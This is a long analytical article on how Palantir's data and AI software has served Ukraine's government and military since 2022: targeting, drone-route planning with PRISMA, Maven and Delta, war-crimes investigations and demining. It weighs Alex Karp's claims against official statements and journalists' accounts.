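# Palantir's role in Ukraine's war effort since 2022

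## Karp's 2022 visit to Kyiv and what official records show

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells data-analysis software. Since 2022 it has supplied that software to Ukraine's government and armed forces, which use it to choose targets in the war against Russia, investigate war crimes, plan mine clearance and keep schools open. Palantir and Ukraine both publicize the arrangement but have disclosed little about it. Most public information comes from official announcements, demonstrations to visiting journalists, and remarks by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp.

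Palantir's software combines records that an organisation keeps in separate systems, so that its staff can search them in one place, lay them over a map or run models on them. Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and others launched the company in 2003. According to Grylls (2024) in *Ukraine’s Secret Weapon*, the CIA's venture-capital fund, In-Q-Tel, invested early, and the first clients included the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. dev.ua's *PayPal billionaire, secret service money and AI training grounds* reports that the investment also gave Palantir access to real intelligence missions, on which it refined Gotham, its platform for defence and intelligence users.

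Palantir's customers include the US Department of Defense, the US Army and Israel's defence ministry (Fortune, 2025). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland had joined them by the end of November 2026 with a contract for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-assisted command software. Palantir's revenue was $1.94 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Fortune, 2026), more than the $1.91 billion its finance chief reported for all of 2022, the year Karp first went to Kyiv (Palantir, *PLTR Q4 2022 Earnings Call*).

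In military usage, *targeting* means finding, identifying and choosing what to strike, and matching it to a weapon. *Data fusion* means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the battlefield. *Battle damage assessment* means finding out what a strike hit and how badly. The *kill chain* is the whole sequence from detecting a target, through the decision and the strike, to checking the result.

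Suppose, in an example based on Grylls's description of Ukrainian artillery, that a radar satellite detects vehicles massing under cloud. An analyst combines the image with an informant's tip and an intercepted message about the same place, a step called data fusion. A commander with more targets than shells ranks this one above the others and assigns it to a gun crew, a step called targeting. The crew receives coordinates, a number of rounds and a time, and fires. Someone then studies new images to see what the shells destroyed. Palantir offers to make each of these steps faster for an army.

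### The June 2022 visit

Early on 1 June 2022, Karp walked across the border from Poland with five colleagues. According to Bergengruen's *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (2024), armed guards then drove them to Kyiv in two Land Cruisers to arrive before curfew. The next day Karp met President Volodymyr Zelensky and Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, in the bunker of the presidential palace. Karp offered to open an office in Kyiv and to deploy Palantir's data and AI software for the country's defence. He believed that together they could "allow David to beat a modern-day Goliath".

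According to the statement that the office of the President of Ukraine (2022) published that afternoon, the two sides discussed "further cooperation" in defence, security and digitization. Karp was "ready to open an office" and to prepare joint developments with Ukrainian specialists. Fedorov spoke about Russian cyber threats and expected the cooperation to strengthen the army. The statement does not mention a bunker or Goliath. It also does not mention artificial intelligence, satellite images, targeting, a contract, a price or a date. The company profile at the end lists Palantir's main customers as "investment banks, special services and hedge funds" and leaves out the US military.

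Read alone, the statement from Zelensky's office could have given the impression that Palantir was mainly an investor that also did some cyber defence work. The office was partly writing for other companies. Zelensky declared during the visit that Ukraine was "open to business", and Fedorov called attracting top international firms a priority. Sheredeha reported in *Palantir, a world leader in software development* that Fedorov's own post that day covered the same points, including an office, joint development and help for the army. The trade outlet C4ISRNET could add little that week beyond Palantir's history with the Pentagon.

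The later accounts disagree about who courted whom, and the official statement cannot settle the question. In Bergengruen's account, Karp made "grandiose promises" and the Ukrainians weren't sure what to think of him. In Grylls's, Zelensky invited Karp and did the selling. "He made a very compelling pitch," said Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice-president for the UK and Europe, who has an obvious interest in saying that Ukraine approached the company.

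Grylls also reported that Palantir was already helping Ukraine before the visit, after an introduction from Western allies. The phrase "further cooperation" is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because "further" in a translated official statement may mean only "future". If Grylls is right, the June 2022 meeting made public a relationship that already existed.

### How the work spread

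Dastin (2023) reported that the office had opened by the beginning of February 2023. The software's military use was also public by then, although a statement eight months earlier had mentioned only the "digital frontline". At an event Palantir hosted in Davos that January, Fedorov said that Ukraine compiled information on enemy troop movements in a situational awareness system "such as Palantir's", and that the military used this information to decide its course of action. A company spokesperson told Dastin that the software helped Ukraine target tanks and artillery, while Karp claimed responsibility for "most of the targeting in Ukraine".

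In May 2023 Fedorov's ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with Palantir, a type of document that normally records intentions and is not binding. Its aims were to catalogue damage to buildings, plan reconstruction, and carry out projects with the support of the armed forces. In Palantir's press release, a deputy minister, George Dubynskyi, said that the ministry had created "a successful point of entry" and had directed the company to many other government institutions. Palantir also confirmed in the release that it was already providing software to Ukrainian forces and helping to resettle refugees, including 110,000 in Britain.

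Bergengruen reported in February 2024 that more than half a dozen agencies were using Palantir's products, including the ministries of defence, economy and education. A month later, Grylls reported that more than a thousand members of the armed forces were using the software in brigade headquarters across the country. Grylls gives no source for that number, but it may well be Palantir's own, since Mosley is the main interviewee in the piece. Palantir did this work with very few people in Ukraine. Grylls reports half a dozen permanent staff, while Bergengruen reports fewer than a dozen local employees.

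The civilian work is easier to follow because the officials in charge have explained it at some length. *Data Company Palantir to Help Ukraine Prosecute Alleged Russian War Crimes* (Dastin, 2023) reported in April 2023 that Ukraine would use the software in its war-crimes cases. Prosecutors had registered more than 78,000 crimes by then and planned to map the positions of Russian units against the sites of the alleged crimes, according to FedScoop's *Palantir to help Ukraine process data in war crimes investigations*. Within a year the count had reached 124,000 potential crimes. The prosecutor general, Andriy Kostin, told Grylls that the system could match a rape investigation in Bucha with a similar incident near Kharkiv, helping investigators trace responsibility up the chain of command. The Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Automation of demining processes and the use of AI* (2024) describes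 a March 2024 agreement on mine clearance, which followed a pilot shown to donors in Zagreb the previous October. Some 156,000 square kilometres of land may be contaminated. The platform is meant to combine survey results, the economic value of farmland and the locations of clearance teams, then advise on how best to clear a given area, with drones or by traditional methods. The 2023 memorandum also emphasised schools, as Bloomberg's *Palantir Signs on For Reconstruction Work in War-Torn Ukraine* (2023) noted. An education official later showed Bergengruen maps of air-raid alerts, power cuts and road conditions, with estimates of how long pupils would need to reach a shelter with wi-fi.

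Officials now also use Foundry, Palantir's general-purpose platform, to digitize regional resilience plans, according to dev.ua. The platform builds damage maps from satellite data and state registers and helps find weak points in power and heat supply. In January 2026, the defence ministry and Palantir opened the Brave1 Dataroom, where approved Ukrainian firms train AI models on combat data.

### Who paid

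Bergengruen reported that, as of February 2024, Ukraine had paid Palantir nothing for its tools and services. She also reported that partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars to offset the company's costs, an estimate based on Palantir's earnings data. According to Grylls, Palantir worked pro bono at first and "the West" began to subsidise it in 2023. Neither writer names a government that paid.

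In the last quarter of 2022, Palantir earned $293 million from governments, including $225 million from the United States and $68 million from all others. Its earnings from non-US governments had grown 26% in a year. Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue officer, attributed the growth partly to a British defence agreement worth up to £75 million and partly to expanded work "supporting pressing global events". The executives gave no figure for Ukraine in their opening remarks on the earnings call. If Taylor was referring to Ukraine, as seems likely, someone was paying for part of the work a little earlier than Grylls says.

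Palantir gave the software away partly to show what its products could do. Bergengruen judges that the company was motivated much more by a wish to shed its reputation as a shadowy spy contractor than by short-term profit.

The terms after early 2024 are harder to establish. The economy ministry described the mine-clearance agreement in detail but gave no price. According to dev.ua, the education ministry still had its tools free of charge in 2026 under a separate memorandum. The government's releases on the Dataroom disclose neither the financial terms nor who owns the datasets, as EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* noted in November 2026. The announcements don't show whether Ukraine's defence ministry now pays for the software its officers use or allies still cover the bill.

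### The second visit and Fedorov's list

Karp met Zelensky in Kyiv again on 12 May 2026. The official notice, the President of Ukraine's *President Met with CEO of Palantir* (2026), gives less detail than the one from 2022. The two men discussed technology for "combat operations and civilian needs" and agreed that their teams would stay in touch. Zelensky's office named no projects, although the two sides had worked together for four years. Karp's recollections in UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* concern the mood in 2022, when there was "a general sense of, wow, we have a daunting task".

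Fedorov, by this time defence minister, was more forthcoming. In social-media posts that Ukrinform's *Zelensky, Fedorov meet CEO of American company Palantir to discuss defense cooperation* and Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* both relayed, he listed three results of the cooperation besides the Dataroom:

- a system for analysing air attacks in detail;
- AI tools for processing large volumes of intelligence data;
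- the integration of technology into the planning of deep strikes, which are attacks far behind the front line, here mostly by long-range drones inside Russia.

Fedorov's description is the most specific official account of the military work. The last item he lists is what PRISMA does, the Palantir software that Ukrainian military intelligence uses to plan drone routes. He mentions air attacks (presumably Russian ones) and long-range drones instead of the tanks and artillery that the company described in 2023. The work may have changed with the war, or Fedorov may have picked the items that sounded best at the time.

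*AI and Ukraine's defence strategy*, the defence ministry's own account of the meeting, describes the tools that officials demonstrated to Karp as "Ukrainian AI solutions" already in use for combat data analytics, target detection and mission planning. It describes joint development with Palantir only as something the two sides "may" do. The minister, however, credited the partnership with deep-strike planning. Both accounts could be true, since Ukrainian teams may have built their own applications on top of Palantir's platform, or the army may run separate systems side by side. But these texts don't show which part of the work is Palantir's, so they can't be used to credit the company with a given strike.

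Official statements establish about as firmly as they can that the cooperation exists and extends to planning attacks on Russia. A serving defence minister has said so on the record, and signed agreements cover much of the civilian side. Fedorov did not identify the units that use the software, say how many strikes were planned with it, or compare results with and without it. A country at war has good reason to keep its units secret. Palantir's Kyiv staff were discreet too, and Bergengruen watched three visitors go in to see them in a room booked under a fake name.

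Secrecy explains less well why the Ukrainian announcements of 2022 to 2026 include no monetary value. When Britain decided to renew its own military agreement with Palantir, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Transparency Notice* (2025) gave the value, £240.6 million, along with the supplier and the purpose, which includes "live operational decision making".

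## What journalists saw the software do

Journalists have described the software in more detail than any official has. Their four main accounts date from December 2022 to May 2026. Palantir hosted the first three demonstrations, and Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, known as HUR, hosted the last.

### A laptop in Kyiv, December 2022

In *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius describes a demonstration that a senior Palantir team gave him in Kyiv with Karp's approval. A Ukrainian technician worked the laptop while two Ukrainian officers watched. The screen showed detailed maps overlaid with other intelligence, mostly from commercial satellites. The maps covered the front at Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine where a few hundred yards separated the two armies. One click brought up thermal images of Russian and Ukrainian artillery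 fire. Another brought up an image, uploaded by a Ukrainian spy, of a Russian tank seen through a picket fence.

The display seems to have stopped there. Ignatius describes the next steps only in the conditional, writing that in a working operations centre the officers could have selected a missile, a gun or an armed drone, and drones could then have confirmed the strike.

The officers gave false names, and one had stripped the unit markings from his uniform. Secrecy also restricted the Kyiv version of the software to a limited set of sensors and AI tools, some of them Ukrainian. NATO advisers outside the country used a larger system that could handle classified data. Even so, the visit is good evidence that, six months after Karp's first meeting with Zelensky, Palantir's software could show satellite images, heat signatures and a spy's photograph on one map of the front.

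### Where the data comes from

Much of what Ignatius saw began as data that anyone can buy. A Palantir tool called MetaConstellation shows users what commercial satellite data exists for a given place and time and lets them request more. Soldiers can send such requests from handheld tablets. The satellites carry several kinds of sensor:

- Optical cameras take ordinary pictures, which need daylight and a clear sky.
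- Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud.
- Thermal sensors register heat. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration sells simple thermal images meant for spotting fires, and artillery explosions show up in them too.

Drone video and reports from people on the ground, such as the spy's report of a tank, add what satellites miss. Civilians had also sent 453,000 reports through eVorog, a Ukrainian chat service, but Ignatius lists eVorog among Ukraine's own systems and does not connect it to Palantir's.

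Ignatius reported Palantir's estimate that roughly 40 commercial satellites would pass over Kherson, the southern city Ukraine had just recaptured, in 24 hours. He wrote that the company normally used fewer than a dozen satellite vendors but could draw on 306 commercial satellites able to "focus to 3.3 meters".

Forty satellite passes a day average one every 36 minutes, and a gun crew that expects return fire can leave long before the next one. If 3.3 metres is the width of a pixel, a tank about seven metres long spans two or three pixels, enough to detect it but not to identify it, although the best commercial satellites capture much finer detail. Satellites alone should therefore be better for finding depots, headquarters and trenches than for finding moving guns, which is presumably why the drones and spies matter so much.

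### London and Kyiv, 2023

In 2023 Palantir demonstrated MetaConstellation at its London office to an essayist for TIME. A wall screen showed thousands of satellites in low orbit. A user picks a place and a time, and the tool schedules a combination of satellites to survey it. Recognition software can run at the source, so users download only the images in which it finds something of value. The tool can also find the intervals when no satellite is overhead, which would help an army move unseen.

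The essayist gave a search of a spot in the Arctic as an example. Because Palantir does not comment on operations, the essay relies on a Ukrainian commander for its account of Ukraine tracking Russian reserves as they came out of hiding. One of the company's engineers explained why it uses software to match data. Intercepted communications are good for identifying something and satellite images for locating it, but no analyst could compare thousands of images with thousands of hours of intercepts.

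According to the essay, "no more than two or three minutes elapse" between the algorithms starting to detect targets and the strike, while older methods might take six hours. The essayist gives no source for either figure. The two or three minutes also exclude any wait for a satellite to pass overhead.

Bergengruen made her trip that October, travelling from Krakow airport to the border with a London-based Palantir employee. In Kyiv, a Ukrainian engineer from the company showed her how the software could sort through data in a few clicks that would once have taken hundreds of people to analyse. AI models could then present officers with the most effective options for a strike. She mentions no particular map, place or target from the screen. Another engineer spoke to her only under a pseudonym.

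Her list of inputs closely matches Ignatius's, down to radar that can "see through clouds". They may have heard the same briefing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had gained access independently.

### One gun through the kill chain

The table shows the steps from detection to damage assessment for a hypothetical Russian gun firing near Bakhmut. It separates what reporters saw from what they only heard about.

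| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A thermal sensor registers the heat of the shot. | Shown: Ignatius saw thermal images of artillery fire. |
| Data fusion | An analyst checks the spot against radar images, drone video or a photograph from someone nearby. | Partly shown: Ignatius saw several sources on one map, but he does not describe anyone matching them to a single target. |
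| Choice of weapon | The software compares the weapons in range and suggests one. | Described by TIME's essayist and, in outline, by Ignatius and Bergengruen. |
| Decision | An officer accepts or rejects the suggestion. | Described by TIME's essayist. |
| Strike | A crew fires or launches. | Described. |
| Check | A drone films the result. | Described by Ignatius. |
| Feedback | The damage assessment goes back into the system. | Described by Ignatius and TIME's essayist. |

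The London visit leaves some doubt about the middle of the table. TIME's essayist learned about the targeting cycle while looking at a screen, and it is unclear from the essay which parts appeared on the screen and which were only explained. Palantir may have shown a simulated choice of weapon.

In the essay, the software suggests the best available weapon and the user has to confirm it. Palantir's strategists told the essayist that they had no interest in turning the tool into an autonomous agent. The essay leaves out who confirms, how long they take and how often they refuse. Those details matter more than having a confirm button, especially if the whole cycle takes three minutes.

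It is also unclear whether Palantir's software matches targets to weapons in practice. Ukraine has had its own program, Kropyva, since 2014. A commander enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and Kropyva calculates the direction and distance of fire. The essayist compares it to Uber because it assigns each target to the nearest battery or launcher. Officers could find a target with Palantir's software, and a Ukrainian crew could then get the firing solution from Kropyva.

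Palantir's claim that its software improves in combat depends on the feedback step. In principle, if the software marked a shape as a howitzer and the drone footage shows a burnt-out tractor, the model that recognises targets gains a corrected example. If the shape was a howitzer but the shells did little damage, the correction applies to the model that matches weapons to targets. Developers can use the results to recalibrate a model or build a replacement, according to the TIME essay. Bergengruen attributes to Palantir the claim that the models improve with each strike, and none of the three writers describes a comparison of a model before and after feedback.

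This feedback also has gaps. Strikes produce corrections only for things the army chose to hit, so a gun the software did not detect stays out of the record unless someone finds it another way. Drone footage of a collapsed building may not show who was inside.

### PRISMA and the flights into Russia

Ukrainian officers were using Palantir's PRISMA to help get drones past air defences to refineries when CNN visited a HUR command post for a report published on 31 May 2026. Unlike artillery, which has to be found before it moves, refineries stay in place, so the difficulty is reaching them.

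CNN had filmed a HUR long-range drone unit before, when only two people could speak on the record, and only under their call signs (CNN, 2024). One was the unit's commander, "Vector". An officer with the same call sign spoke to CNN in 2026. *‘This War Has Now Reached Your Homes’* (Naber, 2026) describes the rules for another press visit to a unit under "Vector" that June: no mobile phones, no filming of faces, and altered voices in any video. CNN probably worked under similar rules.

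Khomenko reports in *Inside Ukraine's Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia* that the screens showed live maps, flight paths and AI-processed data. PRISMA draws on earlier missions, including the drones' routes, where Russia intercepted them, Russian radar coverage and air defence activity. From this it identifies likely gaps and calculates other routes for later flights. Operators can also change flight plans during an operation.

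Vector's unit also sends out hundreds of jet-powered decoys that look like missiles on Russian radar. Some carry a small charge that can destroy an air defence system. Decoys presumably add to the record too, since a battery that fires at one reveals its position. Khomenko does not explain how operators learn where a lost drone came down, or how the software distinguishes an interception from jamming or an engine failure, though the quality of the routes must depend heavily on both.

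The outlets that retold CNN's report differ on how much PRISMA handles. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intelligence uses Palantir AI to strike deep behind Russian lines* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that Palantir's AI "controls thousands of drones simultaneously". A caption in the same article refers to more than a thousand enemy targets. dev.ua's *GUR uses Palantir's PRISMA AI platform to plan massive drone strikes* refers to thousands of routes. Khomenko writes only of "large numbers of drones".

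The figure of thousands of drones probably comes from a remark by Vector. prm.ua's *Deep Inside Russia* (2026), which carries the CNN video, quotes him as saying that "our own software" can work with thousands of drones at once. It mentions PRISMA separately, as something the journalists recorded in the command post. Going by that wording, the program that handles thousands of drones may be Ukrainian, and PRISMA may be a planning tool that runs alongside it.

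According to Naber, Ukraine was launching an average of 200 to 300 drones a night at targets in Russia in June 2026. On a normal night, there would have been far too few drones for the software to control thousands in flight, but it could easily have compared thousands of possible routes for 300 drones. "Thousands of routes" is therefore the most plausible reading, though this is only an inference from the numbers.

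RBC-Ukraine also says PRISMA can survive attacks, because if Russia hit one centre, others would instantly take over all the drones. But prm.ua quotes Vector describing how his people work, in dozens of locations with no single control centre. It makes sense for a unit that Russia is hunting to work this way, with or without Palantir.

A Ukrainian-language retelling, *CNN показав центр управління дронами ГУР з системою PRISMA від Palantir* (Радченко, 2026), describes the system in the footage differently, as one for monitoring air attacks and analysing them in detail. Fedorov had used nearly the same words less than three weeks earlier for a different item on his list of joint projects, so the writer may have confused two products. One product may also do both jobs, since a record of how drones get through air defences is useful to both attacker and defender.

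### What a visitor could not check

Palantir chose the engineers and the examples for the first three demonstrations, and HUR decided what CNN could film. Ignatius told his readers that he was describing a demonstration for a visiting journalist, not a working operations centre. CNN came closest to real operations, but viewers cannot tell from a few shots of a screen in a command post whether the routes on it were any good.

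The reporters in these rooms could not have measured the software's accuracy. They would have needed a sample of the targets it identified, an independent record of what was at those places, and a count of what it missed. Ignatius, Bergengruen and TIME's essayist give no error rate for the tools and no figure for civilians harmed in strikes planned with them, and neither do Khomenko, prm.ua and RBC-Ukraine in their versions of CNN's report. RBC-Ukraine says attacks planned this way are significantly more effective than conventional launches, but gives no number.

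HUR probably has much of the data, at least for the long-range drones. PRISMA depends on a record of which drones Russia intercepted and where, and the same record would show what share got through before and after the unit adopted the software.

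## Karp's claims about software and war, tested against other accounts

Karp has made claims about Palantir's software that no visiting reporter could have checked. In December 2022 he wrote to Ignatius about "algorithmic warfare", meaning the use of software to analyse sensor data and point commanders to targets. He wrote that its power "equates to having tactical nuclear weapons" against an enemy with only conventional ones. On 1 February 2023, at an event Palantir hosted in Palo Alto, California, he said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Dastin reported that Karp also asked at the event who is responsible when an algorithm generates a military decision "and it goes wrong".

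Two weeks later, on 15 February, Karp spoke in The Hague at the first international summit on military AI. He said that a country's ability to identify the right technology and put it to use "will determine what happens on the battlefield", as Capelouto reported in *AI and the military* (2023). Fifty countries, all potential customers, had sent representatives, and Karp told them to look at how much of their defence budgets went to AI.

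Karp's longer writings seem to rely less on Ukraine. In *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, Meyer (2023) summarizes his July 2023 New York Times essay as arguing from an AI arms race, and mentions no argument from Ukraine. According to Fortune (2026), a later manifesto by Karp and the co-author of his 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, does discuss the invasion, but as a lesson about Germany, whose postwar disarmament they consider an overcorrection that contributed to the war.

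Karp sounded more modest by May 2026, mainly because he now gave Ukrainian engineers and soldiers much of the credit, though this may partly have been courtesy to a Ukrainian interviewer. He told UNITED24 Media that Ukrainians had built one of the world's most important targeting systems and that "Parts of that system are us", which the outlet contrasted with his 2023 claim. But in the same interview, according to Litnarovych, in *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive*, he also claimed a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition", which is not far from "most", and said he had to be "very careful" about the details. Two months later he told the German publisher Mathias Döpfner that Palantir's products play "a significant role in Ukraine" and that Russia "doesn't appear to be winning", according to the transcript *Palantir CEO Alex Karp* (2026).

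### What "most of the targeting" could mean

Imagine 100 Ukrainian strikes in one week of early 2023. The numbers here are invented, and the groups overlap:

- In 10 strikes, Palantir's software found the target. For example, a recognition model flagged a vehicle in a satellite image before any person had noticed it.
- In 60, the software handled some of the data. A drone crew may have spotted a gun, and an officer then checked the spot against a radar image on Palantir's map.
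- In 25, officers planned the strike in the software, choosing the weapon or the route.

Karp could truthfully say "most" with these numbers if he meant the 60, even though nine in ten targets came from somewhere else. Palantir's share also depends on which strikes are included in the 100. It could be high among rocket attacks on distant depots and close to zero among mortar rounds fired at a trench the crew can see.

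No public source states what share of targets the software accounted for on any of these readings. The claim that it found most targets has the least support, since the accounts of Palantir's direct service to Ukraine don't count the targets it discovered. The best-supported claim is that it handled some of the data, at least for one kind of target. Ignatius wrote that when Ukraine hit Russian command posts or supply depots, it was "a near certainty" that Ukraine had received the location through the allied system outside the country, which ran on Palantir's platform. The company spokesperson added tanks and artillery to the range of targets but gave no number. In Davos, Fedorov referred to a system "such as Palantir's", so he may have meant other systems too.

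The evidence that officers use the software to plan strikes is good, but it is recent and narrow. It consists mainly of Fedorov's remarks on deep strikes and CNN's visit to the HUR unit that uses PRISMA. Both date from May 2026, more than three years after Karp made his claim.

### Maven, the allied system outside Ukraine

Karp may also have been counting work that the US military did with Palantir's software. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI. Palantir is the main software integrator for its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The system combines many streams of data on one map and marks possible targets. Some of the recognition models it uses come from other parts of the programme, and almost five dozen companies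 were building elements of Maven by the time of the invasion. So Palantir put together the interface and much of what connects to it, but other companies and government agencies supplied part of what it displays.

The fullest account of Maven's use for Ukraine is *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book (Kraus, 2026), reports that by May 2022, after some technical trouble, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest". The Americans avoided the word "target" because it would have implied that they were fighting Russia themselves. These packages often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest.

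Seventy targets a day might well have included most of the depots and headquarters Ukraine could hope to hit, but they can't have accounted for most of the fighting at the front, where Ukrainian guns fired thousands of shells a day.

The sources disagree about how exact the American data was. In an extract from his 2024 book *New Cold Wars*, published in the Australian Financial Review as *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine*, New York Times reporter David Sanger writes that the Americans pointed the Ukrainians in the right direction but stopped short of precise targeting data. A 2025 New York Times investigation found that the partnership, based in Wiesbaden, Germany, sent "precise targeting information" to soldiers in the field. Practice may have differed between weapons or changed over time. GPS-guided rockets need exact coordinates, and the more of that work the Americans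 did, the less remained for software inside Ukraine.

Sanger also describes a meeting at the Polish border between a US officer and a Ukrainian general while Russian forces were advancing on Kyiv. The officer had a tablet running Maven through Palantir's software. The general was sure that his troops had retaken a city, but the American data suggested they had not, and a call to a field commander confirmed this. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that the system's data could be more accurate than a general's own information about his troops.

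Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, or 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by York (2024) in *NYT*. Maven's advantage must therefore have come from speed and volume, since it could search far more images than any team of analysts. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the war put Maven "through its paces" and that it "still wasn't good enough", although the US military saw enough to argue internally that it was very helpful.

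Karp's claim is more plausible for long-range strikes in 2022 and early 2023 if it includes Maven, but Palantir then shares the credit with the American soldiers who operated Maven, the agencies that supplied the intelligence and the other contractors. The service that Palantir provided directly to Ukraine was separate. It may have been part of what Sanger calls "a sort of shadow Project Maven", which the Ukrainians built from commercial satellite images, posts on Twitter and Telegram, drone video and the phone signals of careless Russian soldiers. Sanger doesn't say whose software combined these sources, but the system resembles what Ignatius saw on Palantir's laptop in Kyiv.

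### Delta, Ukraine's own system

Ukraine's Delta battlefield system casts more doubt on the word "most". It grew out of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists from 2014. The drones found targets, but reports reached artillery crews through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time they could fire. According to Méheut and Konovalova (2026) in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Delta began as a shared digital map that replaced those calls. A co-founder, Yaroslav Honchar, told them that NATO financed the work and that the Ukrainian army resisted it for years because it preferred paper maps.

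CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates the start of Delta to 2016. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and the whole defence sector officially adopted it in August 2024. A year later Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered its use at every level and declared it would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, as Janes reported. If units follow that order, anything Palantir's software finds has to pass through Delta to reach most of them.

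Frontline soldiers use Delta on phones and tablets, as do senior commanders, with access that depends on rank and role. In the underground command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, the software put a red frame around a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer logged the coordinates, which placed a marker on a map that every nearby unit could see. Three attack drones took off within minutes. The first one missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other drone teams. The reporters do not mention Palantir in their description of this kill chain.

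Officials credit Delta with large results. It recorded 200,218 confirmed hits by drones in June 2026, nearly double the 105,798 in January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The total includes enemy drones shot down. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between a unit reporting a position and the first shells landing had fallen from at least 20 minutes to three to five minutes.

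Delta logs hits whether or not it helped to cause them, so these numbers don't measure its contribution. Some of the rise may also come from better record-keeping. Units earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to record every one, and a new module replaced paper reports on drone missions in early 2026.

The total still gives a sense of scale. At the nightly rate Naber reported for that June, Ukraine sent 6,000 to 9,000 long-range drones into Russia in the month. Even if officers had planned all those flights in PRISMA and every drone had hit something, the hits would have equalled less than 5% of those in Delta. A count of strikes undervalues the long-range work, because a burning refinery matters more than a destroyed dugout. Karp also made his claim in February 2023, when Delta had fewer users and small attack drones did much less of the killing. His phrase "most of the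 targeting" was easier to defend then than it would be now, and he didn't repeat it in May 2026.

### Whether software decides wars

The best support for Karp's broader claim, that technology decides what happens in battle, comes from the autumn of 2022, when Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. Fedorov told Ignatius that the electronic kill chain had been "especially useful" in liberating the Kherson, Izium, Kharkiv and Kyiv areas. That account warrants some caution because Karp has since backed Fedorov's defence start-up, as the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported.

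Manson's reporting supports the same conclusion. In *Command & Deploy*, another review of her book, the military historian David writes that Maven and the 16 US-supplied HIMARS rocket launchers together let Ukraine hit ammunition dumps, fuel stores and command posts far behind the front. He admits that he and other analysts had credited the rockets without knowing about the software. A year later, upgrades helped the Ukrainians identify mobile targets such as missile launchers and air-defence radars. A Ukrainian officer told Manson that the impact in those months "was huge".

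Kyiv differs from the other places on Fedorov's list because Russian troops had left the region by early April 2022, two months before Karp's visit and before the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending points of interest. Sanger's story of the tablet suggests that some of Maven's data reached Ukrainian generals in time, but the evidence for Delta's role there is stronger. Honchar says he used Delta inside the nearly encircled city to find weak points in the Russian columns, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* also credits Delta with a part in the capital's defence.

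The summer of 2023 is much harder to reconcile with Karp's comparison to nuclear weapons. When Ukraine attacked that June with new Western equipment, it already had Palantir's software, Delta, HIMARS, Starlink and the points of interest from Maven. Defense Priorities, a think tank sceptical of military aid, later recalled that many experts had expected Ukraine's army to cut the Russian-held land route to Crimea within a few months, which it failed to do. Software can help a commander find minefields and trenches, but soldiers still have to get through them under fire.

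The New York Times published Sanger's account the next spring as *In Ukraine, New American Technology Won the Day. Until It Got Overwhelmed* (Sanger, 2024). Russia had barely used electronic warfare in the first year. By 2024, Russian electronic warfare was disrupting drones and sometimes sending HIMARS missiles off course by interfering with their guidance. Field commanders also said that the picture of the battlefield had never reached soldiers in the trenches as planned. That may have changed since, given how many now use Delta. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, had told Ignatius in December 2022 that will and the latest technology gave Ukraine "a decisive advantage". By the following summer, in the Australian Financial Review extract, he was saying that on some days the war looked like World War I.

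Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had been blunter. "The tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine," he told a conference in November 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *LaPlante pokes Silicon Valley 'tech bros'* (2022). He said "hardcore production of really serious weaponry" was what mattered. He refused to name companies, and he may not have had Palantir in mind, since the Pentagon was arguing with SpaceX about Starlink at the time. The analyst Roman Schweizer thought LaPlante was preparing for a budget fight, and LaPlante did go on to predict billions of dollars for production lines.

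LaPlante also said that Ukraine was not holding its own with AI. That was too sweeping if Manson is right that American soldiers had by then been sending Ukraine possible targets from an AI system for about six months. LaPlante's argument about production is better supported. Sanger concluded in 2024 that Ukraine's ability to repel the invasion arguably depended more on basic weapons and ammunition, above all artillery shells, than on new technology.

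Deep strikes in 2026 give Karp a newer argument, because software is well suited to planning routes past air defences. But the results are uneven or unknown. Drones reportedly struck or tried to strike several warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries on 24 and 25 July, including one as far away as Yekaterinburg, and OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, found no reports of what the attacks achieved. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced an attack on an oil platform and two cargo ships the same weekend. CNN saw PRISMA at HUR, a different agency, and nobody has shown that the SBU uses it to plan strikes.

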